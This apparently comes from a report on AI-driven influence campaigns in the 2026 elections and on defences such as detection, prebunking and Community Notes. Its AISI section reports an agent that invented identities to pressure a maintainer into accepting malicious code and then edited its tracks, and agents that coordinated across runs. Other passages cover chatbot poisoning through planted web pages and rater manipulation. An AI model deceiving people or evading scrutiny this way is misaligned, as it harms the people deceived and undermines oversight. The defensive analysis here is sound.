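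Cyabra's *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* summarises some of this work first-hand. It reports coordinated fake accounts in five of the six races, mainly in the replies to candidates' own posts on X. This does not quite match UA.News' statement that about one in nine posts looked inauthentic in each race. The one-in-nine and 99.8 per cent figures are second-hand, so they deserve some caution.

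If fake accounts wrote one post in nine on X as well, the average fake post there got about a sixtieth as many views as the average real one, which would mean most fake accounts reached very few people. But the 99.8 per cent figure classifies views by who posted, regardless of whether the post was true. When an influencer with a real account shares a Storm-1516 video, the views count as a real user's. A few fake accounts could therefore start a rumour that real people then spread to nearly everyone who saw it.

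Replies can also matter when few people read them. A candidate's staff may read a hundred hostile comments beneath a post and decide that voters dislike a policy. Cyabra's count of posts ended two weeks before the election, so it missed Election Day, when inauthentic activity on X peaked and false results for Michigan and Ohio drew 3.4 million views.

The number of fake accounts is an estimate. If Cyabra's method caught every fake account but also wrongly flagged one real account in 20, about 7,800 of the 19,300 flagged accounts would belong to real people. The researchers did not establish who was behind the networks, and a Cyabra vice president, Keith Noble, said that people run some of the fake profiles themselves. So the one-in-nine figure doesn't measure how many posts AI agents wrote. There is also no evidence that the fake accounts changed anyone's vote.

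### Finding and removing the accounts

Platforms find fake accounts mainly by their behaviour. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company removes influence networks because their operators coordinate and hide who they are, regardless of what they post. This approach would have helped in Houston, where the posts looked harmless. It also means the platform doesn't have to decide whether each political claim is true.

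Coordination leaves patterns that independent people would rarely produce. Suppose that two unconnected accounts each post once a day at a random minute. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability that they post in the same minute on three given days is

(1/1,440)³ ≈ 1 in 3 billion.

Even this would not be enough to remove them. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so roughly 170 innocent pairs would match by chance. Real people also post at the same time, for instance during a televised debate. Cyabra therefore combines timing with other evidence, such as when the accounts opened and whether they repeat the same talking points.

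Agents that vary their wording and timing would remove some of this evidence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect an arms race in which detectors can make a campaign more expensive but never reliably stop it. They suggest testing detectors on simulated swarms, so that defenders learn about new tactics before facing them. They also warn that a genuine protest movement can look coordinated, because its members suddenly start posting about the same thing. A platform that removes too many accounts will silence some of these protesters. Platforms may also profit from leaving fake accounts up, since these inflate the engagement figures they show to advertisers.

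Varied writing does not hide everything. The operators in Iran sent all their traffic through servers in the United States and Canada, and Meta still found them. Buying accounts can also expose an operator. Meta has noticed that scammers increasingly specialise, with some creating accounts and others using them, and that investigators can look for the handover. IntelEye's purchase of 10,000 accounts would have involved a similar handover. Nine out of ten of those accounts did not work, perhaps because platforms had already blocked many.

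Removing fake accounts rarely ends a determined campaign. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert operation on Meta's platforms, suddenly stopped earlier in 2026 and returned a month later. AI agents could speed up such a return. If they run on open-weight models, a platform can remove their posts and accounts but cannot ask the model's developer to cut off their access. Meta publishes technical traces of the networks it finds so other companies can search for the same operators.

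Platforms can remove fake accounts before anyone has established who is responsible. Meta's August report mentioned commercial activity from Israel without naming IntelEye, whose role became public in September. If a misaligned AI were behind a network, platforms could remove its accounts while still believing the network belonged to a foreign government. But they would expect the removals, or pressure on that government, to stop the network.

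### Deception nobody ordered

In the September campaigns, people had set up the agents to use false identities. In July 2026, an agent began using false identities without being told to, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, inside a simulated computer network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models.

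In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent of each other.

That agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, where anyone can propose changes. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

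The agent was trying to finish its task, not to set people against each other, and no agent tried to break out of the test system. The agent used the same trick as a false consensus, inventing several people to convince one real person, but only to get one piece of code approved.

The conditions of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI is not sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or whether it partly took the exercise for fiction.

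The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often agents would deceive people in ordinary use, but better evidence that an AI can use false identities without anyone suggesting them. Unlike the coin-collecting agent, which had learned the wrong goal, AISI's agent pursued the goal it was given but used methods nobody wanted. An agent tasked with getting a data centre approved might likewise discover that a quarrel among the opponents would help. No known agent has done this, and to do it an agent would need to understand the opponents much better than AISI's agent understood the maintainer.

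Agents in different runs also cooperated in a way AISI had not planned. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the messages. Lasting accounts and coordination are part of the definition of a swarm, although these agents were trying to solve a puzzle, not run an influence campaign.

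AISI's security staff noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They shut down the runs within an hour. They could then reconstruct events from records of each agent's activity, which showed that one had considered adopting a new identity after the challenge. The maintainer refused the code without having these records. Investigators would probably not have them either for an agent running on a hostile operator's computer.

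## What the public knows about AI, and whether teaching helps

The maintainer who rejected the agent's code in AISI's test could judge the code itself, regardless of who seemed to be recommending it. Few people can judge a political video or a chatbot's answer that way. Most people doubt that they can spot AI-made material, and tests suggest they are right. Teaching helps somewhat, but some lessons also make people distrust true news.

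### Self-rated and tested knowledge

In a survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 76 per cent thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell AI-made pictures, videos and text from human work, but 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report, and about three in five said they had no training in AI.

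These surveys asked people to rate their own knowledge. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, tested people's knowledge by asking what ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Only 28 per cent chose the correct answer, that it predicts the next words from patterns it has learned. About 45 per cent thought it looked up an exact answer in a database. The mistake matters because a database returns nothing when it has no entry on a subject, while a language model can still write a confident-sounding paragraph.

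Tests of detection give worse results. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers and found that people correctly sorted real from AI-made material 52 per cent of the time for text, 53 for images, 57 for videos and 62 for voices. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In an online quiz that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged images and got 62 per cent right. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners recognised a cloned voice as AI-made about 60 per cent of the time, and mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80 per cent of the time.

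All the tests used AI systems older than those of late 2026, so people would probably do no better now. Participants also knew that some of the material was fake, unlike someone scrolling on a phone.

### The Talarico video

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas in 2026, had taught at a middle school in San Antonio. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an X account in the name of a former pupil posted the Russian Storm-1516 videos that spread there before the midterms. In them, a man accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him.

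The accusation was false. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports a telephone interview on 21 October with the real former pupil, who said he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He thought someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page. The fake was not very good. The lips did not quite match the words, the body hardly moved and the voice was flat.

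By then AI tools were repeating the claim. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt, describes tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools if anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot chatbots repeated the false accusation. So did AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, which cited pages that did not discuss the subject.

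The useful answer was that, the day before, an unknown account had posted an unverified video accusing him. A bare "yes" would have been literally true, but a voter asking the question wants to know whether the accusation has any basis.

Nobody has shown that the chatbots' answers lost Talarico votes, or counted how many people saw them. Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) suggests that exposing the smear may have stopped it before it could damage his campaign. But IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that some copies were still online on 27 October with hundreds of shares.

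### Portal Kombat

The Russian network known as Portal Kombat, or Pravda, seems to be trying to reach chatbots, whereas Storm-1516 may have reached them by accident. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, the former CIA officer Anthony Vinci repeats NewsGuard's count that the network published more than 3.6 million stories in 2024. That is nearly 10,000 a day, spread over hundreds of websites in dozens of languages.

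Hardly any people read the network's articles. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* describes how a journalist at the German broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site. It had published over 800,000 articles in three years, and about 80 per cent of its sources were channels on the messaging app Telegram. The articles contained invented stories and translation errors, and the journalist concluded that they were meant mainly for chatbots. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that chatbots run on.

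Such a story could get into a chatbot's answer if a developer includes it in the text the model learns from, which usually takes months, or if the chatbot finds it while searching the web. The Talarico claim almost certainly came from a web search, since it turned up within a day. Web search also makes it easy to plant a story. The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* describes a reporter who published a single blog post naming himself the world's best hot-dog-eating technology journalist. Leading AI tools repeated the claim within 24 hours.

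If one page is enough, publishing the other 3.6 million may be unnecessary. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning. NewsGuard had reported a month earlier that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, and that its 33 per cent included answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

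They think most of the remaining failures are due to "data voids", subjects on which reliable pages are scarce, so a search finds whatever else there is. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in response to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories on subjects no serious newspaper had covered.

A later test by NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also gave fairly good results. In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time and let it pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the search results themselves.

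These findings can be reconciled with the Talarico case because NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of every falsehood that NPR used, and some were months old. On the morning of 21 October, almost no reliable information about the Talarico video was available. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots in this early period by questioning them just before it published each of its own articles. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing the new article, while others went on making the same mistake.

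Language also affects which sources a chatbot finds. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, examined 18,263 answers from four AI tools during Latvia's 2026 election. The tools cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6 per cent of Russian answers but only 4 per cent of Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the vote, so the cause was probably the way the tools search rather than a new campaign. Citing a source also isn't the same as agreeing with it. Still, a Russian speaker and a Latvian speaker in Riga could ask about the same candidate and get answers based on very different sources, which could help anyone who wanted to keep the two communities apart.

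### What a user would have to know

A Texan who asked Gemini about Talarico on 21 October would have needed to know that it had probably summarised web search results without contacting anyone. She would also have needed to know that the story was a day old, and that often nobody has checked a story that new.

She would have had to open the sources AI Overview cited, not just read the list, to see that they did not mention the accusation. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine claims in AI Overviews were not supported by the cited pages.

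Asking a second chatbot, as Vinci recommends, would not have helped in this case. A Gemini user who turned to Copilot would have got the same false claim again and perhaps felt surer of it. Two chatbots that search the same web are no more independent than two intelligence reports that draw on one hacked database. The former pupil's denial was much stronger evidence, but few voters could have phoned him, and most would have had to wait for a reporter to do it.

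The wording of a question also affects how often voice assistants repeat false claims. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports a NewsGuard test of 20 such claims. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated the falsehood in 5 per cent of cases when asked neutrally. When users asked as if the claim were true, the rate was 10 per cent for ChatGPT and 20 per cent for Gemini.

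Some people exploit the belief that a chatbot is a neutral authority. DCNews' *Chatbotul care răspândește teorii ale conspirației despre Europa* describes American influencers who post screenshots from a chatbot called Uncensored AI to support conspiracy theories, including one about the murder of Charlie Kirk. A reader who doesn't know that a company can build a chatbot to talk like this may mistake the screenshot for evidence.

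### Two opposite mistakes

Ignorance about AI can help an attacker in two ways. Some people think a covert AI campaign is impossible, so they ignore a true warning about one. Others think anything may be fake, so they dismiss true evidence.

Suppose a warning about an AI campaign to divide people is 20 times as likely to appear when there is a campaign as when there isn't. Someone who had put the chance of a campaign at 5 per cent should raise it to about 51 per cent, but someone who had put it at one in 10,000 should raise it to only about 0.2 per cent, and would see no reason to act. The warning may also sound like a conspiracy theory. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) argues that false stories about AI spread easily because people understand it poorly, and that rivals could tailor them to each group's fears. After hearing enough of those stories, people may dismiss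 a true report that an AI is behind a quarrel.

Researchers have paid more attention to the opposite mistake. In 2019 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a dishonest person gets when true evidence can pass for fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a probability. A voter sees a recording that has passed an AI detector. Let g be the share of such recordings that she believes are genuine before any check, s the chance that the detector flags a fake, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a genuine one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recording is genuine is

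g(1 − f) / [g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s)],

and the liar's dividend is one minus this number. If the detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings, a voter who thinks that 90 per cent are genuine is left with about a 2 per cent doubt. If she thinks only half are genuine, the doubt is 18 per cent. The recording and the detector are the same in both cases. Anyone who convinces people that fakes are everywhere therefore helps every guilty politician, without having to make a single fake.

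Digital signatures would remove most of the doubt about signed recordings but increase it for unsigned ones. Suppose that 90 of every 100 recordings are genuine and that 72 of those are signed. The unsigned recordings would then be 18 genuine ones and 10 fakes, and the chance that an unsigned recording is fake despite passing the detector would rise from about 2 per cent to 11 per cent. A frightened witness whose old phone cannot sign recordings would therefore be harder to believe.

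*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, reports the best experiments on whether the lie works. More than 15,000 American adults learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was fake. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video of it, perhaps because they treated video as close to proof. The experiments predate the realistic AI videos of 2025 and 2026, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

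Claiming that footage is fake can also fail because people distrust the person making the claim. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that damaging footage of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares the replies with those to a real deepfake from Sudan, and finds that people trusted Ardol's post less and were more uncertain about it. Many cited his bad reputation, and others told him to stand by what he had said. They were judging Ardol more than the footage, which is sensible if he deserves his reputation, but the same approach could harm an unpopular person who is telling the truth.

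### Labels

Labelling a message as AI-generated appears to do little to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed AI-written messages about public policies to 1,601 Americans. They told some participants that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. About 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or to how accurate people thought the message was.

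This makes some sense, because an argument for paying student athletes is as good or as bad whoever wrote it. But the force of a fake video depends entirely on the event having happened, so a label should matter more. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), an experiment with deepfakes of Joe Biden, reached the hopeful conclusion in its title.

A label must also be visible. In March 2026 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an 85-second advertisement in which an AI-made James Talarico appeared to read out and comment on his old posts. It carried the words "AI GENERATED", which critics called easy to miss, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico*. Other producers, such as Storm-1516, have no reason to label their material at all.

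### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, teaches people how a manipulation technique works before they meet it, so that they can recognise it. A short video might explain scapegoating with a harmless example from a cartoon. Viewers can then spot the technique whichever group is being blamed, so nobody has to predict the next false story.

Roozenbeek and colleagues made five such videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). In six controlled experiments with 6,464 participants, viewers became better at recognising the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. The researchers then ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked 22,632 users a single test question within about a day. People who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than those who had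 not.

Five points is a small gain, but an advertisement costs only a few cents a view. If 10 million people watched, half a million more would be able to name the trick the next day. Naming it may not stop them from sharing the post, and the YouTube question did not test whether it does.

A 2025 Instagram trial by van der Linden and colleagues looks much better. They showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users. Those who then took a quiz were 21 percentage points better than a control group at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the difference remained five months later. But only 806 people answered the quiz, about one for every 470 who saw the video. People who answer a quiz in an advertisement are probably more attentive than the rest, so I don't expect the figure to hold for everyone.

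Other evidence suggests that the lesson fades sooner. Maertens and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with more than 11,000 people and found that the effects of texts and videos could last about a month, while those of a game faded faster. People lost the benefit mainly because they forgot the lesson, and reminders made the benefit last longer. An attacker who can choose when to act could wait until people forget, so a government or platform would have to repeat the videos regularly.

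### Better judgement or more suspicion

Critics say that inoculation makes people call everything false. The dispute turns on a distinction that a simple score can hide. Let H be the share of false items that a person calls false, and F the share of true items that the same person wrongly calls false. The ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that someone starts with H at 60 per cent and F at 20 per cent, so d′ is about 1.1. If a lesson raises H to 70 and leaves F alone, d′ rises to about 1.4 and judgement has improved. If the lesson also raises F to 30, d′ stays at about 1.0 and the person has only become more suspicious.

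That suspicion can do a lot of damage, because most news is true. If 50 of 1,000 stories are false, the suspicious person catches five more false stories but rejects 95 more true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on two inoculation games in this way. They found that players had mostly become more willing to call news false, but no better at telling real news from fake. Simchon and colleagues later pooled 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that people did get better at telling the two apart, without becoming more suspicious in general. The larger analysis deserves more weight, although some of the researchers had helped to develop the inoculation method. The games may also differ from the videos in their effects, since a game that consists mostly of fake news gives players little practice at recognising real news.

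Ordinary warnings do seem to cause the problem. Hoes and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. A campaign that tells citizens the internet is full of AI fakes could easily increase the liar's dividend in the same way. Vinci's advice to "trust no one" is dangerous for somebody reading about a flood warning, though it is sound for a spy, who expects most of his contacts to have a motive for lying.

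### What to teach

AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can do, how they produce their answers and where they go wrong. Short lessons can help with the narrow task of recognising fake images. In *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes*, Geissler and colleagues (2025) tested five such lessons, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved recognition by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. Practising with both real and fake images probably teaches people to trust the real ones as well as doubt the fakes. But lessons about the visual flaws in today's fakes will go out of date as developers remove those flaws.

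Knowledge of how chatbots find their answers should stay useful for longer, because data voids will exist whichever model does the searching. Alyukov and colleagues want users to learn about data voids and how to verify claims at the same time, so that the lesson doesn't just make them cynical. Some governments, such as Sweden's, already give households advice on false information. Few trials have tested whether lessons about chatbots change what people do months later.

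Being able to recognise AI-generated content sometimes doesn't help. Earlier in October 2026, two influencers posted a 45-second clip of a phone call as proof that an Ohio clinic had just discharged Talarico after mental health treatment. According to Common Dreams' *Right-Wing Smear Campaign Against James Talarico Collapses in Mere Hours*, the call was real and lasted six minutes. In the part they left out, the clinic's employee repeatedly said she had no record of him. Because the audio was real, even a perfect deepfake detector would have passed the clip. But anyone who compared the dates could have seen that Talarico was at a festival in Texas the day before his supposed discharge.

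## Notes, feeds and identity checks on platforms

Few people who heard the edited call about James Talarico would have looked up where he was the day before. A platform can put that sort of check directly under a post, so people see the correction with the claim. X does this with Community Notes, in which users write short corrections and other users decide which ones appear. Platforms can also reorder the posts in people's feeds, or require proof that a real person owns each account.

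### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter (now X) began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Contributors write notes on posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, 84 per cent of a note's ratings had to be favourable for it to appear under the post. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject the other side's. An organised group could therefore have put its own notes under its opponents' posts.

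In February 2022 Twitter switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that the company's researchers developed:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ (the rater's intercept) is how generous this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, iₙ (the note's intercept), measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. X shows the note to everyone if iₙ reaches about 0.40.

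The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit all past ratings, without any data on people's politics. Two people who keep rating notes in opposite ways therefore end up at opposite ends of the scale. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these ends closely match the political left and right.

Suppose that raters form two equal camps with factors of +1 and −1, that μ is 0.3, and that every rater's intercept is zero. If 90 per cent of the first camp and 10 per cent of the second like a note, then

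0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0.9 and 0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 0.1.

Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.20, so the note stays hidden. If 75 per cent of each camp likes a note, fₙ is zero and iₙ is 0.45, so the note appears.

The advantage over voting is clearest when one camp turns out in larger numbers. Suppose 190 of the first note's 200 raters come from the camp that likes it. Then 171 of them and one of the other ten rate it helpful. That is 86 per cent of the raters, enough to pass the old rule. The formula still gives 0.20, because each camp has its own equation however many of its members vote.

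The real algorithm also penalises large values, a technique called regularisation, and the penalty is five times heavier on the intercepts than on the factors. The algorithm therefore attributes as much of a note's support as it can to raters' viewpoints before raising the note's score. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, so a good note may need more ratings to score well.

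X uses only one scale of viewpoints. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), it does this to avoid overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. One scale can capture a country's main political division but may miss others. If the left and the right shared a prejudice against a small religious minority, X might treat a note that repeated it as a point of agreement between the two sides.

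Bridging seemed to choose better notes than voting, the old rule. In a Twitter survey, people who saw a note chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by voting. In a later survey of newer notes, the figure for the bridging algorithm was 26 per cent.

The switch may also have changed how contributors rated notes. Bertani and colleagues compared ratings from before and after it and found that contributors divided less neatly into two opposing camps afterwards, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent. The pattern was similar among people who contributed in both periods. However, the system was growing at the same time, so the new formula may not be the only cause.

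### Whether notes arrive in time

*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) compared posts that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by 62 per cent on average. Users were also more likely to delete their own post if it had a visible note.

But the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and posts with notes typically got half of their first 36 hours' reposts in 6.25 hours. Suppose for simplicity that the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours. After 18.1 hours, about 13 per cent remain, and a note that prevents 62 per cent of those reduces the total by only

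0.62 × 0.13 ≈ 8 per cent.

A direct measurement came out slightly higher. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that notes reduced reposts after the note appeared by 46 per cent, but reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.6 per cent and views by 5.5 per cent. The Russian videos about Talarico would probably have spread mostly before a typical note appeared.

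X displayed only 10.1 per cent of the notes in Chuai and colleagues' data. Some of the rest were surely bad or unnecessary, but Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, cite a study of misleading posts with accurate notes, in which X never showed users the note on 74 per cent of the posts. Coverage also varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that only 5.8 per cent of Polish notes reached helpful status, against an average of 10.9 per cent in languages with more than 1,000 notes.

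Notes would have done little in Houston, because the invitations to the two rallies contained no obvious falsehood to correct. They also would not have reached the chain letters in Myanmar, which spread as private messages.

### Notes written by AI

Writing and rating notes both take time. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. AI can shorten the first wait. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers use AI models that pass quality checks to propose notes, but human raters still decide which notes appear.

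The most active of these writers belongs to X itself. It wrote 41 per cent of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that X displayed, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes. When it and someone else both wrote about a post, it was first 60 per cent of the time. The number of notes displayed each day grew by 86 per cent between September 2025 and September 2026. People are still needed, since 30 per cent of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal.

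Li and Bakker, who are independent of X, tested their own AI note writer on 1,597 posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found its notes helpful more often than human ones, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Yet X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. Under X's rules, the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The AI also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a drawback if fake videos are the main worry.

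Faster writing leaves volunteers with more notes to rate. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) suggest saving raters' time by reusing notes that have already been rated helpful. Of 340 claims with a helpful note on X, 140 also turned up on Bluesky, a smaller rival, and almost half of the matching posts appeared after the note was ready. Reusing notes could help against a swarm that posts the same rumour on several sites. But more than a quarter of the matches their software made between notes and posts were wrong.

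Having one model write half of the notes that people see also carries a risk. X trained part of its note writer on what raters had previously found helpful, and a model that learns to win approval may learn to write convincing notes rather than accurate ones. Raters can check the sources, but in the persuasion experiments people were poor at noticing false claims. If a planted story misled the model, the same error could appear under many posts.

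### False raters

Bridging is harder to cheat than voting, because extra support from one camp adds little. But the algorithm places raters in camps using only their past ratings, so one operator could control accounts that appear to come from opposing camps and have them all rate a note the same way.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well this would work against the basic formula, using X's published ratings in a simulation. Several of the researchers work for X. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold, at a cost of about $30 a note. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed over it at that cost.

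X has since added a check that compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X asked to rate it. If the scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. An attacker can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked one contributor in a hundred, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. That would stop a hobbyist but not an organisation with a budget like the Internet Research Agency's. Reusing the same accounts on many notes would save money but make them easier to find, because X looks for groups that keep rating the same things.

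Hiding a true note may be easier than promoting a false one, since it requires only disagreement. Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated raters and found that a minority of 5 to 20 per cent could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently voted down anything helpful, no helpful note got through, even though these raters weren't coordinating. The simulation depends on assumptions about how honest people rate, and 12 per cent of X's contributors is a lot of accounts. It would be about 5,100 of the 42,521 raters on the posts in Li and Bakker's test alone. But a hostile AI that had published a forgery would usually need to delay the correction by only a day.

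### Changing the order of posts

A platform can also influence people just by reordering the posts in their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 1,250 American users of X over ten days. Participants installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility towards the other party or contempt for democratic rules, then moved those posts down the feed for some people and up for others.

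On a 100-point scale, people who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party than people whose feeds stayed the same, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Unlike the study of Russian tweets in 2016, this study assigned the feed changes at random and measured affective polarisation directly.

The feed's two-point gain is smaller than the 12-point gain among Democrats who talked to a chatbot playing a Republican, but a feed reaches everyone who uses the platform. If 2 per cent of users had the conversation, the average gain across all users would be 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 points, about an eighth of the feed's gain. The comparison is rough, because the participants in the feed experiment had volunteered, and the experiment's ten days were too short to show whether the effect would grow or fade.

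The experiment suggests that an attacker may not need to write propaganda. Real people already post plenty of hostile things, and whoever controls the ranking can show those posts to more readers. That could be the platform's owner, a hacker, or an AI that the platform has put in charge of the feed. Such an AI might do this without intending to divide people, if it had learned that angry users stay longer. Outsiders could try something similar by using fake accounts to like and share the angriest posts from both sides. Fact-checkers would have nothing to correct if the posts were sincere opinions, though a platform could still remove the fake accounts for their behaviour.

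The same power makes ranking a promising defence. It works against hostility from any source, so nobody has to establish whether the author is a neighbour, a Russian employee or an AI. Piccardi and colleagues reranked feeds with a browser extension, so users could adopt this defence without waiting for the platform.

A filter that hides angry posts can hide some that are true and important. A Rohingya villager who accused soldiers of a massacre would have sounded hostile to the army, and a feed that hid such posts would have helped the people responsible. This is a good reason to let users choose the filter and to publish its rules. I would also want to see how it affected reports of real abuses before any platform switched it on for everybody.

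### Proof that an account belongs to a person

False raters, false crowds and false sharing all depend on one operator having many accounts. Proof of personhood is a way to show that a real person owns an account and, ideally, that this person has no others. The simplest version requires a passport or an eye scan, but the platform, or anyone who hacks it, can then link every post to a name or a body.

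In a more private version, a separate organisation checks the person once and puts a secret digital token on their phone. The phone can then prove to a platform that it holds a valid token without revealing which one, and the platform accepts each token only once. The platform can tell that the person is new, but not who they are.

This would have been a serious obstacle for IntelEye, which ran its AI agents on accounts it had bought in bulk. It would also have helped the software maintainer in the British government's test, whom an agent used invented identities to pressure. On Community Notes, a false rater's main expense is keeping accounts. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that stricter identity checks would raise that expense, but warn that they would also exclude legitimate contributors.

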